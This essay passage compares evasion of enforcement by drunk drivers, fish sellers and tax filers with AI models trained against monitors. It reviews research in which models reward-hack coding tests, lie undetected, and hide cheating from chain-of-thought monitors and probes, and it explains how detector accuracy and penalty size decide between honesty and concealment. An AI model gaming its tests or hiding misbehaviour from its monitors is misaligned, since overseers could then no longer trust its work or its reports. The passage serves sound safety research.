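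The number of drunk drivers caught also suggests that people avoided the fixed checkpoints. Police caught fewer drunk drivers per night at fixed sites when they held checkpoints more often, but more frequent checkpoints had no such effect at rotating sites. An officer at a fixed site might have thought that drunk driving was falling, when many of the drivers had only learned to avoid the site.

One result fits this explanation less well. In the week after the campaign, police held one more checkpoint at the second-best site in each area. Stations with fixed checkpoints had never used that site during the campaign, so it was an obvious alternative for drunk drivers. Yet police there caught 32% fewer drunk drivers than at the same kind of site in the comparison group. Where checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63% fewer.

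Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who encountered a checkpoint on the first road guessed that the police might be on the second too. If so, the fixed checkpoints produced a diffusion of benefits because drivers did not know how narrow the campaign was. The effect on the second road lasted only about 39 days.

It is still unclear why the fixed checkpoints did not significantly reduce accidents. Some drivers may have switched to roads outside the top three, or the accident figures may have varied too much for a small improvement to show. Only 60% of stations ran the final checkpoint, which makes its results less certain. Even so, the experiment is good evidence for rotating checkpoints when drivers have other roads to use.

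### Fish sellers who kept selling out of sight

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. In 2015, the national fisheries service sent inspectors to markets to fine anyone who sold it. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, used this campaign to measure hidden sales, which researchers can rarely observe. Their surveyors posed as ordinary shoppers and asked for hake even when none was on display.

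The experiment covered 106 groups of sellers, each of which moved between several street markets during the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of the groups to inspections. The fine was US$200, about two weeks' earnings for a typical seller, and the inspectors also confiscated the fish. Some areas, both with and without inspections, received letters, posters and flyers asking consumers not to buy hake in September.

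Inspected sellers reacted in two main ways. Some hid the fish, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban began. Selling fish frozen before the ban was also illegal, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many sellers admitted to the undercover shoppers that the "frozen" hake was fresh.

The researchers measured how likely a shopper was to find hake at a stall and compared this with markets that had neither inspections nor an information campaign.

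| Type of campaign | Change in stalls selling fresh hake openly | Change in stalls selling any hake, including hidden or frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | −17.8 percentage points | −13.0 percentage points |
| Information for consumers only | −13.3 percentage points | −13.1 percentage points |
| Both | −17.9 percentage points | −13.9 percentage points |

With inspections alone, open sales fell by 4.8 percentage points more than total sales. At face value, about a quarter of the apparent improvement was concealment. The true share could be much higher or lower, because the estimates in the last column are too uncertain to rule out no effect on total sales. For the information campaign, there was almost no gap between the two measures, since sellers gain nothing by hiding fish from customers who no longer want to buy it. Shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake where the campaign was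 the only intervention.

Concealment became more common as the month went on. By the end of September, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it. This way of avoiding fines also seems to have spread to Chilean markets without inspections, much as the benefits of policing sometimes spread to neighbouring areas in the reviews. About 4% of sellers in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected area hid or froze hake, compared with none in markets further away.

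Even undercover shoppers would have missed some changes. They recorded whether a stall would sell them hake, but not how much it sold. A seller who halved his sales out of fear would look the same as one who changed nothing. The shoppers would also have missed sellers who sold hidden fish only to regular customers, as the most careful drug dealers did with their drugs.

### When does it help to be unpredictable?

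Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also randomly assigned areas to different inspection schedules. In some areas inspectors followed a regular timetable, and in others they came on days sellers could not easily predict. Unpredictable inspections reduced the availability of hake in any form by about 19 percentage points. Predictable inspections reduced it by only 6 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant.

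Sellers who moved between markets could exploit a regular inspection timetable. They sold more hake at the markets where, and on the weekdays when, they had not met an inspector. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the fisheries service chose which markets to inspect within each group.

The researchers also compared one inspection a week with two. More frequent visits should make sellers more afraid of a fine, but they also give sellers more chances to learn what the inspectors overlook. Two visits a week reduced hake sales by 7 percentage points, compared with 16 for one visit. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak say the more frequent visits backfired, but a difference this large could easily be due to chance. Their model also predicts that frequent inspections become the better choice again in the long run, once sellers have learned all they can.

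Unpredictable enforcement can work worse than predictable enforcement if it spreads inspectors too thinly. Suppose a seller works at two markets and will stop selling hake at either one if the daily chance of an inspection there is at least 30%. If the inspectors have 40 percentage points to divide between the markets and give each one 20%, he keeps selling at both, but if they give one market all 40%, he stops selling there. With 80 percentage points, they can give each market 40% and stop him at both, whereas if they concentrated on one, he would keep selling at the other.

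The best enforcement plan also depends on what offenders already believe. Banerjee and colleagues used the results from Rajasthan to simulate other campaigns. Because drivers there did not expect checkpoints on the less popular roads, the best plan was a campaign of about 100 days that convinced them the police were checking every road. If drivers had known how the police planned their campaigns, the best plan would have lasted only 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road. Its main purpose would have been to show drivers that a crackdown had begun. The police have not tested the model's recommendations in a new experiment.

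### Companies that changed another line

Companies in Ecuador had an even easier way to adapt. They paid tax on their profits, which are revenue minus costs. In 2011 and 2012, the tax authority compared companies' old tax returns with records from customers, banks and customs. It sent almost 8,000 notices to companies that seemed to have reported too little revenue. Each notice asked the company to correct its return.

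Most companies did not respond to the notices. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that only 11% to 19% filed a new return, depending on the tax year. Some notices never arrived, but many companies probably thought the tax authority would not pursue them. It could not legally prosecute a company for failing to respond unless it had delivered the notice in person.

Companies that did increase their reported revenue added an average of 93 cents for each dollar the authority said was missing. But they also reported 96 cents in extra costs for each dollar of extra revenue. A company with $100,000 in missing revenue would add about $93,000 in revenue and $89,300 in costs, so its taxable profit would rise by only about $3,700.

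These companies seem to have adjusted their returns to the figure the authority could see. When the notice included that figure, more than a third of the companies that filed new returns matched it exactly. The first notices gave no figure, and companies that raised their reported revenue after receiving one added only 36 cents for each missing dollar. This suggests that many were still underreporting after their correction.

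Some of the added costs may have been genuine. A company that hides part of its revenue may also leave out real costs so its profits don't look suspiciously low for its size. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that honest mistakes explain most of the pattern. The extra costs closely matched the extra revenue even when the amounts were very large, and companies often put them in hard-to-check categories, such as "Other Administrative Costs".

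Because the notices were about past years, the companies could not change what they had actually earned or spent. The study therefore isolates changes in reporting, which most crime studies cannot do. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the notices made companies more honest on later returns.

The companies' response was so complete partly because it was easy. A fish seller who hides his hake loses customers who don't think to ask for it, and a drunk driver may have to take a longer route home. A company only has to report higher costs. This carries some risk, but Carrillo and colleagues point out that the authority could not tell real costs from invented ones without a full audit. The notices were meant to avoid the expense of such audits.

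## Do AI models trained against a detector stop misbehaving or hide it?

The companies in Ecuador corrected the figure the tax authority could check, then changed one it could not. AI developers risk a similar result when they penalise a model for behaviour that a monitor flags, because the penalty depends on the monitor's score, not the behaviour itself. In experiments, some models trained this way have largely stopped cheating, but others have kept cheating while the monitor's score fell to zero.

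### How the penalty works

Most of these experiments use programming problems, because a computer can check the answers. The developer gives the model a problem and at least one test that the program should pass. The model usually writes some reasoning and then the program. A program that passes earns a reward of 1, and one that fails earns 0. The model can also earn the reward without solving the problem, for example by writing a program that returns the result the test expects. This is a form of reward hacking, or cheating for short.

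A monitor scores each answer for signs of cheating, from 0 for none to 1 for clear signs, and the developer subtracts that score from the reward.

| Answer | Reward from the test | Monitor's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating that the monitor detects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating that the monitor misses | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An honest solution and undetected cheating earn the same total. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes those with above-average totals more likely. Suppose it writes two honest solutions, two honest failures, three answers with detected cheating and one with undetected cheating. If the honest solutions and the undetected cheating each earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 3/8, so training reinforces the undetected cheating as strongly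 as each honest solution. If the problem is too hard for the model to ever solve, training reinforces only the undetected cheating.

Over thousands of problems, the model may learn to solve more of them or to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It does not need to know that a monitor exists, because training makes answers with high total scores more common.

The monitor's score falls whether the model stops misbehaving or hides it, so researchers need a held-out check, meaning a test of behaviour that plays no part in the training reward. For programming problems, this usually means extra tests. A program that only returns the expected result for the visible test will probably fail them.

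### When the reasoning stops showing the cheating

Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, where the model may write that it intends to cheat before it does. In March 2025, OpenAI showed that a model trained against such a monitor can keep misbehaving while its reasoning starts to look harmless. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) both describe this result.

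Outside researchers could not examine that experiment directly because it ran on a company's internal systems. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 paper, reproduces the effect in two programming environments with open models, which anyone can download. The model could earn the reward honestly in one environment, based on simple Python problems, but only by cheating in the other, called Largest Island. In both, models rewarded jointly for the task and for a good monitor score learned to produce harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to cheat.

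The Python result is more informative than the Largest Island result because the models could have solved the Python problems instead of cheating. In Largest Island, a model that stopped cheating would have earned nothing for the task, so undetected cheating was the only way to do well on both parts of the reward.

The same paper reports that linear probes still flagged most of the cheating after the monitor that read the models' reasoning had stopped working. Linear probes are simple classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. But the models had learned to satisfy only the text monitor, so this doesn't show how well probes would work as part of the reward.

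### What a score of zero can mean

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested whether a low monitor score is good evidence that a model has stopped cheating. They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading companies' models, on 400 basic Python problems. Each problem had one visible test, which alone determined the reward, and two held-out tests. They counted an answer as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a held-out one. After training without a monitor, the model cheated on 98% of its answers and never passed all three tests.

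Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its answer. A model that copies the expected result from the visible test has little to work out, so it should settle early. The researchers cut the reasoning short, had the model answer at once, and counted how often it gave its original answer. One monitor did this at five points in the reasoning and the other only once, a quarter of the way through. A third monitor was a probe.

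All three monitors could recognise cheating to some extent before training began. Given one cheating answer and one honest answer, they scored the cheating answer higher 73% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A fourth monitor, a language model that read the whole answer, did no better than guessing, so Zhou and Tao left it out of the training.

They then trained the model three times with each monitor, changing only the random starting conditions. The table shows the results for the two monitors that cut the reasoning short, based on 128 answers at the end of each run.

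| Monitor | Run | Median monitor score | Cheated | Passed all tests | Failed the visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 1 | 0 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| Five points | 2 | 0 | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Five points | 3 | 0 | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| Single point | 1 | 0 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| Single point | 2 | 0 | 13% | 30% | 56% |
| Single point | 3 | 0 | 9% | 34% | 56% |

The median score was zero in all six runs, but the share of answers that cheated ranged from 9% to 94%. The average score was no more useful, since with the single-point monitor, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average. Much like the Queensland officer who stopped writing phone tickets and could not tell why, a developer who looked only at these scores could not tell whether a model had stopped cheating or was hiding it.

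In the three runs with less cheating, the model seems to have been trying to solve the problems. Of the answers that passed the visible test in those runs, 70% to 79% also passed the held-out tests, compared with at most 3% in the other runs. Zhou and Tao also read 90 of the answers that failed the visible test and judged 88 to be genuine attempts with mistakes.

This is weak evidence that the penalty prevented cheating. Every monitored run began with a mixture of honest and cheating answers, and most later shifted to almost all cheating. The unmonitored run shifted at step 54 of 120, but one monitored run did not shift until step 96, so the three better runs might have shifted too if training had continued. There was also only one unmonitored run, so it is unclear how often a model would stay mixed for 120 steps without a penalty.

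Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their set-up made a score of zero easy to reach. They penalised an answer only if its score was above the average for its group, so training pushed scores down without aiming for any particular level. They also treated two programs as the same answer only if their text matched, apart from spacing. An honest program can be written in many ways, so a model that was solving the problems could get a low score by writing its solution differently each time.

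The cheating figures are also imperfect. An honest program with a bug could pass the single visible test and fail a held-out one, so the true rate in the best runs may be below 9%. If anything, that would make the gap between the runs larger, and the monitor's score still doesn't reflect it.

The probe runs show what happens when a monitor does not work, and they provide no evidence that the model learned to hide its cheating. The model cheated on 95% to 97% of its answers in all three runs, while the probe's score stayed at about one billionth from the first recorded step, before the model could have learned to lower it. The researchers had tested the probe on the model's internal activity at the end of its program. During training, they took the reading after adding a short exchange in which the model confirmed that it had answered truthfully. At that point the probe gave almost everything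 a score of zero, so the model faced almost no penalty.

### Penalising only the final answer

If penalising a model's reasoning makes it less informative, an alternative is to penalise only the output. OpenAI proposed this, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. The paper finds that the reasoning can still come to look safer than the model's behaviour is, and identifies two causes.

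Training that targets only a model's answers can also affect its reasoning, because the same model writes both. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning as well.

Training against a monitor that sees only a model's outputs can also change the model's reasoning, because the outputs depend on the reasoning that comes before them. Suppose a model writes 100 responses, and the reasoning mentions cheating in 50 of them. The monitor flags 40 of those 50, but only 20 of the other 50. Of the 40 responses it doesn't flag, ten have reasoning that mentions cheating. If training reinforced only the unflagged responses, the share with reasoning that mentions cheating would fall from 50% towards 25%.

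The paper also tests a remedy for each cause and reports that the remedies together gave a better combination of informative reasoning and task performance than ordinary training.

Zhou and Tao describe a 2026 paper in which Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that concealment learned from penalties on outputs alone can also carry over to tasks not used in training. A developer who penalised only a model's outputs on programming problems might then find that its reasoning had become less informative on other tasks.

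Reasoning can be uninformative even when nothing is penalised. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models with rewards that conflicted with their instructions. The models followed the reward over the instructions in 87% of answers on average, but a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. The models' reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, even though their answers could be three times too long.

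Harmless-looking reasoning in a model that cheats therefore doesn't prove that a penalty taught it to hide. Researchers also need to know what the reasoning looked like before the penalty, or what it would have looked like without one.

This question now matters in practice because companies have accidentally given their training systems access to the reasoning of models they later released. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the language models that graded answers during training had been able to read the chain of thought. The company investigated and found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less informative. Redwood Research largely agrees in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, but points out that OpenAI's measurements could have missed a small effect on rare statements.

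The affected grader handled 1.5% of the responses used to train one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the reasoning in one in a thousand of those responses mentioned a dangerous goal, and the grader marked down only those. The model might learn not to mention such goals without any change in a general measure of how informative its reasoning was. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something like this at about 3%. The reviewer also suggests that spillover from training on outputs may be a bigger problem than the accidental grading.

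Anthropic has made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, and made the same error with two earlier models.

### Models that largely stopped cheating

*The Obfuscation Atlas*, the 2026 paper whose programming environment Zhou and Tao adapted, reports that a model trained against a deception detector may stay honest or learn to hide its deception, depending partly on how strong the detector and the penalty are.

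*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a penalty that reduced cheating. The researchers' monitor reads a model's internal activity while it writes a program. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the answers that passed the visible tests involved cheating. With a strong penalty based on the monitor, this share fell to between 1% and 5%. When the researchers repeated the experiment once with a larger model of 14 billion parameters, the share fell from 96% to 4%.

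Concealment probably doesn't explain these results, because a separate language model, rather than the monitor, judged whether each passing answer was honest. That language model had also labelled the examples used to train the monitor, so the two may miss some of the same cheating. But hidden tests also checked whether the honest answers were correct. The share of all attempts that were both honest and correct rose from 3%–6% without the penalty to about 16%–19% with it, so the trained model was solving more problems.

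In the same study, training against a different detector led to concealment. This detector used only the words in the text, and it worked well before training. By step 240, cheating had returned to 46% of passing answers, and the detector missed 339 of 344 cases. The researchers' own monitor, which was not part of the reward in this run, still flagged 96% of them.

It is unclear how well the successful result would apply to cheating that a model learns by itself. Jiang and colleagues used prompts that allowed the model to cheat because, with a neutral prompt, it cheated in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. The training runs were also short, and the researchers say longer training or more capable models might produce concealment faster.

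In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat without any such prompt. They trained it ten times under each condition. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors could use only its answers. With a simple penalty based on either a probe or a language model judge, most runs still ended in cheating.

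The size of the penalty does not seem to explain this. Wong and colleagues calculated the average reward under a hypothetical monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. Cheating would earn 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, because an honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and rarely led to a penalty. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes reduced cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a real monitor's mistakes if they follow a pattern, which random mistakes do not.

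The judge also became less accurate as the model trained against it. In the three runs that the researchers checked, its accuracy fell by 43%. When three other language models that had played no part in the training judged the same answers, their accuracy fell by 30% to 34%.

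## What decides whether such training produces honesty or concealment?

Researchers have tried to explain these mixed results by varying one training condition at a time. A model is more likely to end up honest when the detector misses very little and when honest work can earn the reward. A small penalty may not stop the misbehaviour, but a large one makes hiding it more valuable.

### How many lies the detector catches

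The clearest test of detector accuracy is Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They built about 65,000 conversations in which a user asks about information the model has. In one, the model runs a smartphone app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation comes with a truthful answer and a false one.

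The experiment imitates a company that relies on cheap raters, who prefer a lie to the truth unless something alerts them to the lie. A probe reads the model's internal activity and flags suspected lies for a more careful reviewer. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. The researchers used a formula, not human raters, to turn these values into choices. It picked an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

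Suppose the detector has a true positive rate of *t*, and a model lies without any idea which lies the detector will miss. Its average reward is

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

A truthful answer earns a reward of 1, so honesty earns more on average whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. If a model trained against a detector that catches more than a third still lies most of the time, it has probably learned to tell lies that the detector misses.

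Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. One, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reinforces a model's above-average answers, as in the programming experiments. In their study, a second model, trained to predict the raters' choices, scores eight answers to each question. If one of the eight is a lie that scores well, the first model will learn to produce more lies like it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, making the answer the rater chose more likely relative to the other. The model writes nothing during training, so it never tries out a new kind of lie that training could reinforce.

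With GRPO, models trained against detectors that caught more than 90% of lies were mostly honest. When the detector caught less than about 70%, more than 85% of the models' answers were lies, and almost all of them got past the detector used in training. With DPO, lying increased only gradually as the detector got worse, and it stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave looked more closely at three of the models:

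| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied in 22% of its answers, so two of these three became more honest. But before using either method, the researchers trained the model to imitate the answers that raters had chosen, and the resulting model did not lie much. The honest models may therefore have partly kept the honesty they had after this step, rather than gained all of it from training with the detector.

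The 70% threshold is approximate. The paper puts it at about 60% in one place and about 75% in another. The threshold also depends on how much information the scoring model has about the detector's mistakes. When the researchers gave the scoring model direct information about which lies the detector had caught, instead of leaving it to infer this from raters' choices, GRPO needed a better detector to produce honest models.

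A more accurate detector may help partly because it leaves fewer undetected lies to learn from. Raising the detection rate from 57% to 95% cuts the number of missed lies from 43 in every 100 to five. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the share of lies jumped much more sharply than the scoring model's ability to recognise lies that would go undetected.

Catching more lies also means flagging more honest answers. On this dataset, raising the detection rate from about 68% to about 91% increased false alarms from 0.1% to only 1% of truthful answers. To catch more than 99% of lies, the detector had to flag over 10% of truthful answers.

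False alarms matter more if nobody reviews them. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers penalised every flagged answer automatically, which would save tens of thousands of expensive reviews. Models were mostly honest when the detector caught 80% to 90% of lies, but they lied more again when it caught over 90%. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the penalised honest answers gave the scoring model extra information about what sets off the detector. This result comes largely from a single model, so it may not hold up.

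DPO looks safer in this experiment, but it may produce a less capable model. Models usually become more capable when training lets them try out their own answers, and the same exploration that leads them to undetected lies also leads them to better honest answers. The experiment didn't measure how useful the answers were, so it can't show how much usefulness a developer would lose by choosing DPO.

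### Which mistakes it makes

A developer can measure a detector's true positive rate before training, but the model may then misbehave in ways that were not in the data used to build the detector. Wong and colleagues trained a model to write short biographies and rewarded detail, which encouraged it to make up facts. Their probe caught 68% of the problem answers in the data used to build it, but only about 30% of those that appeared during training. If the rate fell similarly in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a detector that started close to the range that produces honesty would end up far below it.

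Detectors can also differ in how much accuracy they lose during training. Wong and colleagues compared four language model judges on their programming task. All four had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable judges tended to lose less of it as training went on. A model trained against the strongest judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for a model trained against the judge used in most of their experiments. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict improved one of them and made another worse.

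They also built a probe from examples of cheating in three earlier training runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, none ended in cheating. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the problems. But in the new runs, unlike the repeated ones, the model's internal activity changed in a way that lowered the probe's scores by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector can therefore become less reliable even while the rate of cheating stays low.

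Some researchers avoid this problem by having the probe read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. Changes to the trained model's internal activity then can't affect the score unless they change what it writes. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used this approach to train a 12-billion-parameter model to correct its own factual errors. The complete system was 58% less likely to make false claims.

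Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model initially making fewer errors. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which helped it avoid later errors, and 13 came from the errors those corrections fixed. A probe can therefore provide a useful reward, but most of the improvement depended on a monitoring system that kept running after training.

### How large the penalty is

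Wong and colleagues' programming task shows why a small penalty can fail. A program earned 0.5 points if it ran and another 3 if it passed the tests. A cheating program earned the full 3.5 points unless the monitor flagged it. The table extends their calculation for a monitor that is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes at random.

| Penalty when flagged | Average reward for cheating | Honest attempt, 20% succeed | Honest attempt, 35% succeed | Honest attempt, 49% succeed |
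|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 2.15 | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.82 |
| 3 points | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 6 points | −1.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.37 |

With a penalty of 1.5 points, cheating yields a higher average reward than honest work at all three success rates, even without concealment and with a monitor that catches nine cheating programs out of ten. In the experiments, penalties of this size did not reduce cheating at all.

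A penalty of 6 points makes honest work the better choice on average, but it also makes escaping detection more valuable. A cheating program earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and loses 2.5 if the monitor catches it, so a model can gain by learning which cheating the monitor misses.

Wong and colleagues found evidence of both effects. When the monitor accounted for more of the reward, runs were less likely to end in cheating. When the monitor was a probe, these runs also showed larger changes in internal activity that lowered the probe's score, although this relationship was weak. The strongest version doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, so even a slightly lower score earned more reward. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up giving only wrong answers with low probe scores. It no longer earned the task reward and was learning mainly to satisfy the probe.

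Wong and colleagues say that this result goes against one finding of Taufeeque and colleagues in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Both teams saw a model's internal activity shift away from what a probe detects. In the earlier work, this happened when the researchers built the probe into the training calculation, which then gave the exact changes to internal activity that would lower the probe's score. A penalty subtracted from the reward provides only a number for each answer. Wong and colleagues found that this penalty also caused the shift, but only after cheating had become common. The model had first learned to cheat in ways the probe had never detected well.

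The two papers also used different models and tasks, so this disagreement may not be about penalties at all.

### How far the model can move from its starting point

Developers often add a second penalty that has nothing to do with misbehaviour. It grows as the trained model's answers become less like those of the model it started from, which helps to prevent nonsense. This is called KL regularisation, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In Cundy and Gleave's GRPO experiments, the model was trained to maximise

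*R* − *β* × KL

where *R* is the reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose only one in 100,000 of the starting model's answers would be a lie that the detector misses. A model that always told such lies would have a divergence of about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000. If *β* is 0.1, the penalty is 1.15, so an undetected lie is worth 2 − 1.15, or 0.85 points, less than the 1 point for telling the truth. If *β* is 0.05, the lie is worth 1.42 points and the model does better by lying.

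The experiments followed this pattern when the detector caught about 68% of lies. About 90% of the model's answers were undetected lies when *β* was below 0.05, and the share of lies fell towards zero as *β* increased. With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, *β* made much less difference. Under DPO, changing *β* had little effect, and lies stayed below 10% even when the penalty was tiny.

The detection rate that a developer needs therefore depends on the other training settings. Cundy and Gleave found a threshold of about 70% with *β* at 0.1. A smaller *β* weakens the regularisation penalty and would probably have raised that threshold, and they point out that developers now use ever smaller values to train reasoning models. Regularisation helps only if the starting model is honest. If the model already lies, the same penalty discourages it from stopping.

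### Whether honest work can earn the reward

On hard problems, a model has few honest successes for training to reinforce. Wong and colleagues trained their model on three sets of programming problems, of which it could initially solve 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a monitor, all the runs on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easiest. Cheating also appeared about 70 training steps later on average on the easiest set. Doubling the length of training on that set made little difference, so the easier problems prevented some cheating rather than only delaying it. Runs with monitors showed the same pattern.

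Without a monitor, cheating earned the full 3.5 points however easy the problem was, but on easier problems it beat the average score by less because more honest programs also passed. Suppose the model writes 16 programs for a problem and one of them cheats. If three of the others pass honestly and the rest fail, the cheating program scores 2.25 points above the average. If seven pass honestly, it scores only 1.5 points above, and training also reinforces the seven honest programs.

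Difficult problems may also make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that ordinary training made the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters easier to monitor. The improvement was much smaller when the researchers used only problems that the model solved at most half the time. These models faced no penalty for misbehaviour, so the result shows how informative their reasoning was, not whether they hid anything.

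### When two rewards conflict

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) divide the reward into one part for a model's output and another for its reasoning. They predict that the reasoning will become less useful for monitoring when the two parts conflict. Yan and Hewitt cite the work as evidence that this happens in training.

For example, suppose a model earns one point for a program that passes a test and another for reasoning that doesn't mention cheating. If it can pass only by cheating, failing honestly and cheating openly each earn one point, while cheating with harmless-looking reasoning earns two. If the second point were for writing the reasoning in English, the reward wouldn't favour concealment, because the model could describe its cheating in English and still earn both points. If that point were for describing the program accurately, the reward would favour openness.

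*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that created a conflict of the first kind. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on very hard maths problems, using a faulty checker that accepted any negative number as correct. A monitor read the model's reasoning for signs that it was exploiting the fault. The model learned to write what looked like a genuine solution and then give an answer that exploited the fault. It did this less when the researchers added a reward for reasoning that made its answer easier to predict.

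Rewards for reasoning can cause milder conflicts even when no monitor is involved. In a later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 120-billion-parameter model for reaching correct answers with shorter reasoning, which makes a model cheaper to run. A language model judge rated how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The drop was small, but the training was not meant to make the reasoning less informative.

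Rewarding openness directly does not reliably solve the problem. Anwar and colleagues cite MacDermott and colleagues (2025), who rewarded models when a monitor reached the right verdict about them and found limited and inconsistent improvements. This may be because a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model little information about what to change in its reasoning.

In one of Yan and Hewitt's tasks, models had to score two answers that people had rated as equally good, but the reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. The models' reasoning earned no reward or penalty. They gave the biased scores at least 93% of the time, and a monitor could learn almost nothing about this from their reasoning. Identical models trained with a fair reward did not develop the bias. The conflict here was between the instructions and the reward, so Kaufmann and colleagues' distinction covers only some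 of the cases in which a monitor fails.

### Small models and artificial tasks

The most precise findings are the least likely to apply elsewhere. Cundy and Gleave's thresholds come from models with up to 8 billion parameters, simulated raters and a single dataset written by language models. Every lie contradicted a fact stated in the conversation, and the detector had been trained on examples of the same kind. Wong and colleagues' results on penalties and difficulty come from a single small model, although it cheated without being prompted to, which makes the task more realistic than many others.

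It is unclear whether larger models would be easier or harder to keep honest. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, although all of them were mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. The detector worked slightly better on larger models. But larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, so they might learn which lies succeed after the detector misses only a handful.

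The objection about size applies less to Yan and Hewitt's results, since one of their models had 120 billion parameters. But their rewards were artificial. In the programming task, a program earned the reward only if it passed some tests and failed others, a rule no developer would choose on purpose.

Experiments on larger models than Cundy and Gleave's have also produced encouraging results. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, used a monitor of internal activity to guide the training of a 20-billion-parameter model. Cheating stayed close to zero even when they trained the model for twice as long as usual, and the model solved more problems honestly than one trained without the monitor. However, they had built the monitor to recognise known flaws in the task, so the experiment did not test it against an unexpected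 kind of cheating. Experiments on a more capable model in 2025 also found that training against monitors did not readily teach it to reason about a hidden task without being detected.

None of these experiments involves as much training as a leading company's model receives. In its review of OpenAI's accidental grading, Redwood Research says that even a tiny fraction of that training could exceed the total used in almost any study of how reasoning becomes uninformative. OpenAI also tested the effects of deliberate pressure on reasoning. Nearly all of these tests affected more responses than the accidental grading did in its released models, yet the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood Research considers this good evidence about those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but not about rare mentions of dangerous goals.

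## How far does the comparison between offenders and trained models hold?

Comparing offenders with models in training helps predict what can go wrong, but not how it happens. The two face similar incentives but respond differently. A thief who fears arrest can decide to wear a disguise, whereas a model can end up hiding its cheating without any fear or decision, because training has made hidden cheating more common.

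### Two similar calculations

In Friehe and Miceli's model, an offender who gains *b* from a crime and spends *x* on hiding it expects to make

*b* − *p*(*x*)*s* − *x*

where *p*(*x*) is his chance of detection and *s* is the penalty. When developers include a monitor in training, each answer earns

*R* − *α* × *M*

where *R* is the reward for the task, *M* is the monitor's score and *α* is the weight that developers give to that score. Training makes answers with a high total more common.

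| | Offender | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Benefit from the crime | Reward for the task |
| Penalty | Chance of detection times the punishment | Monitor's score times its weight |
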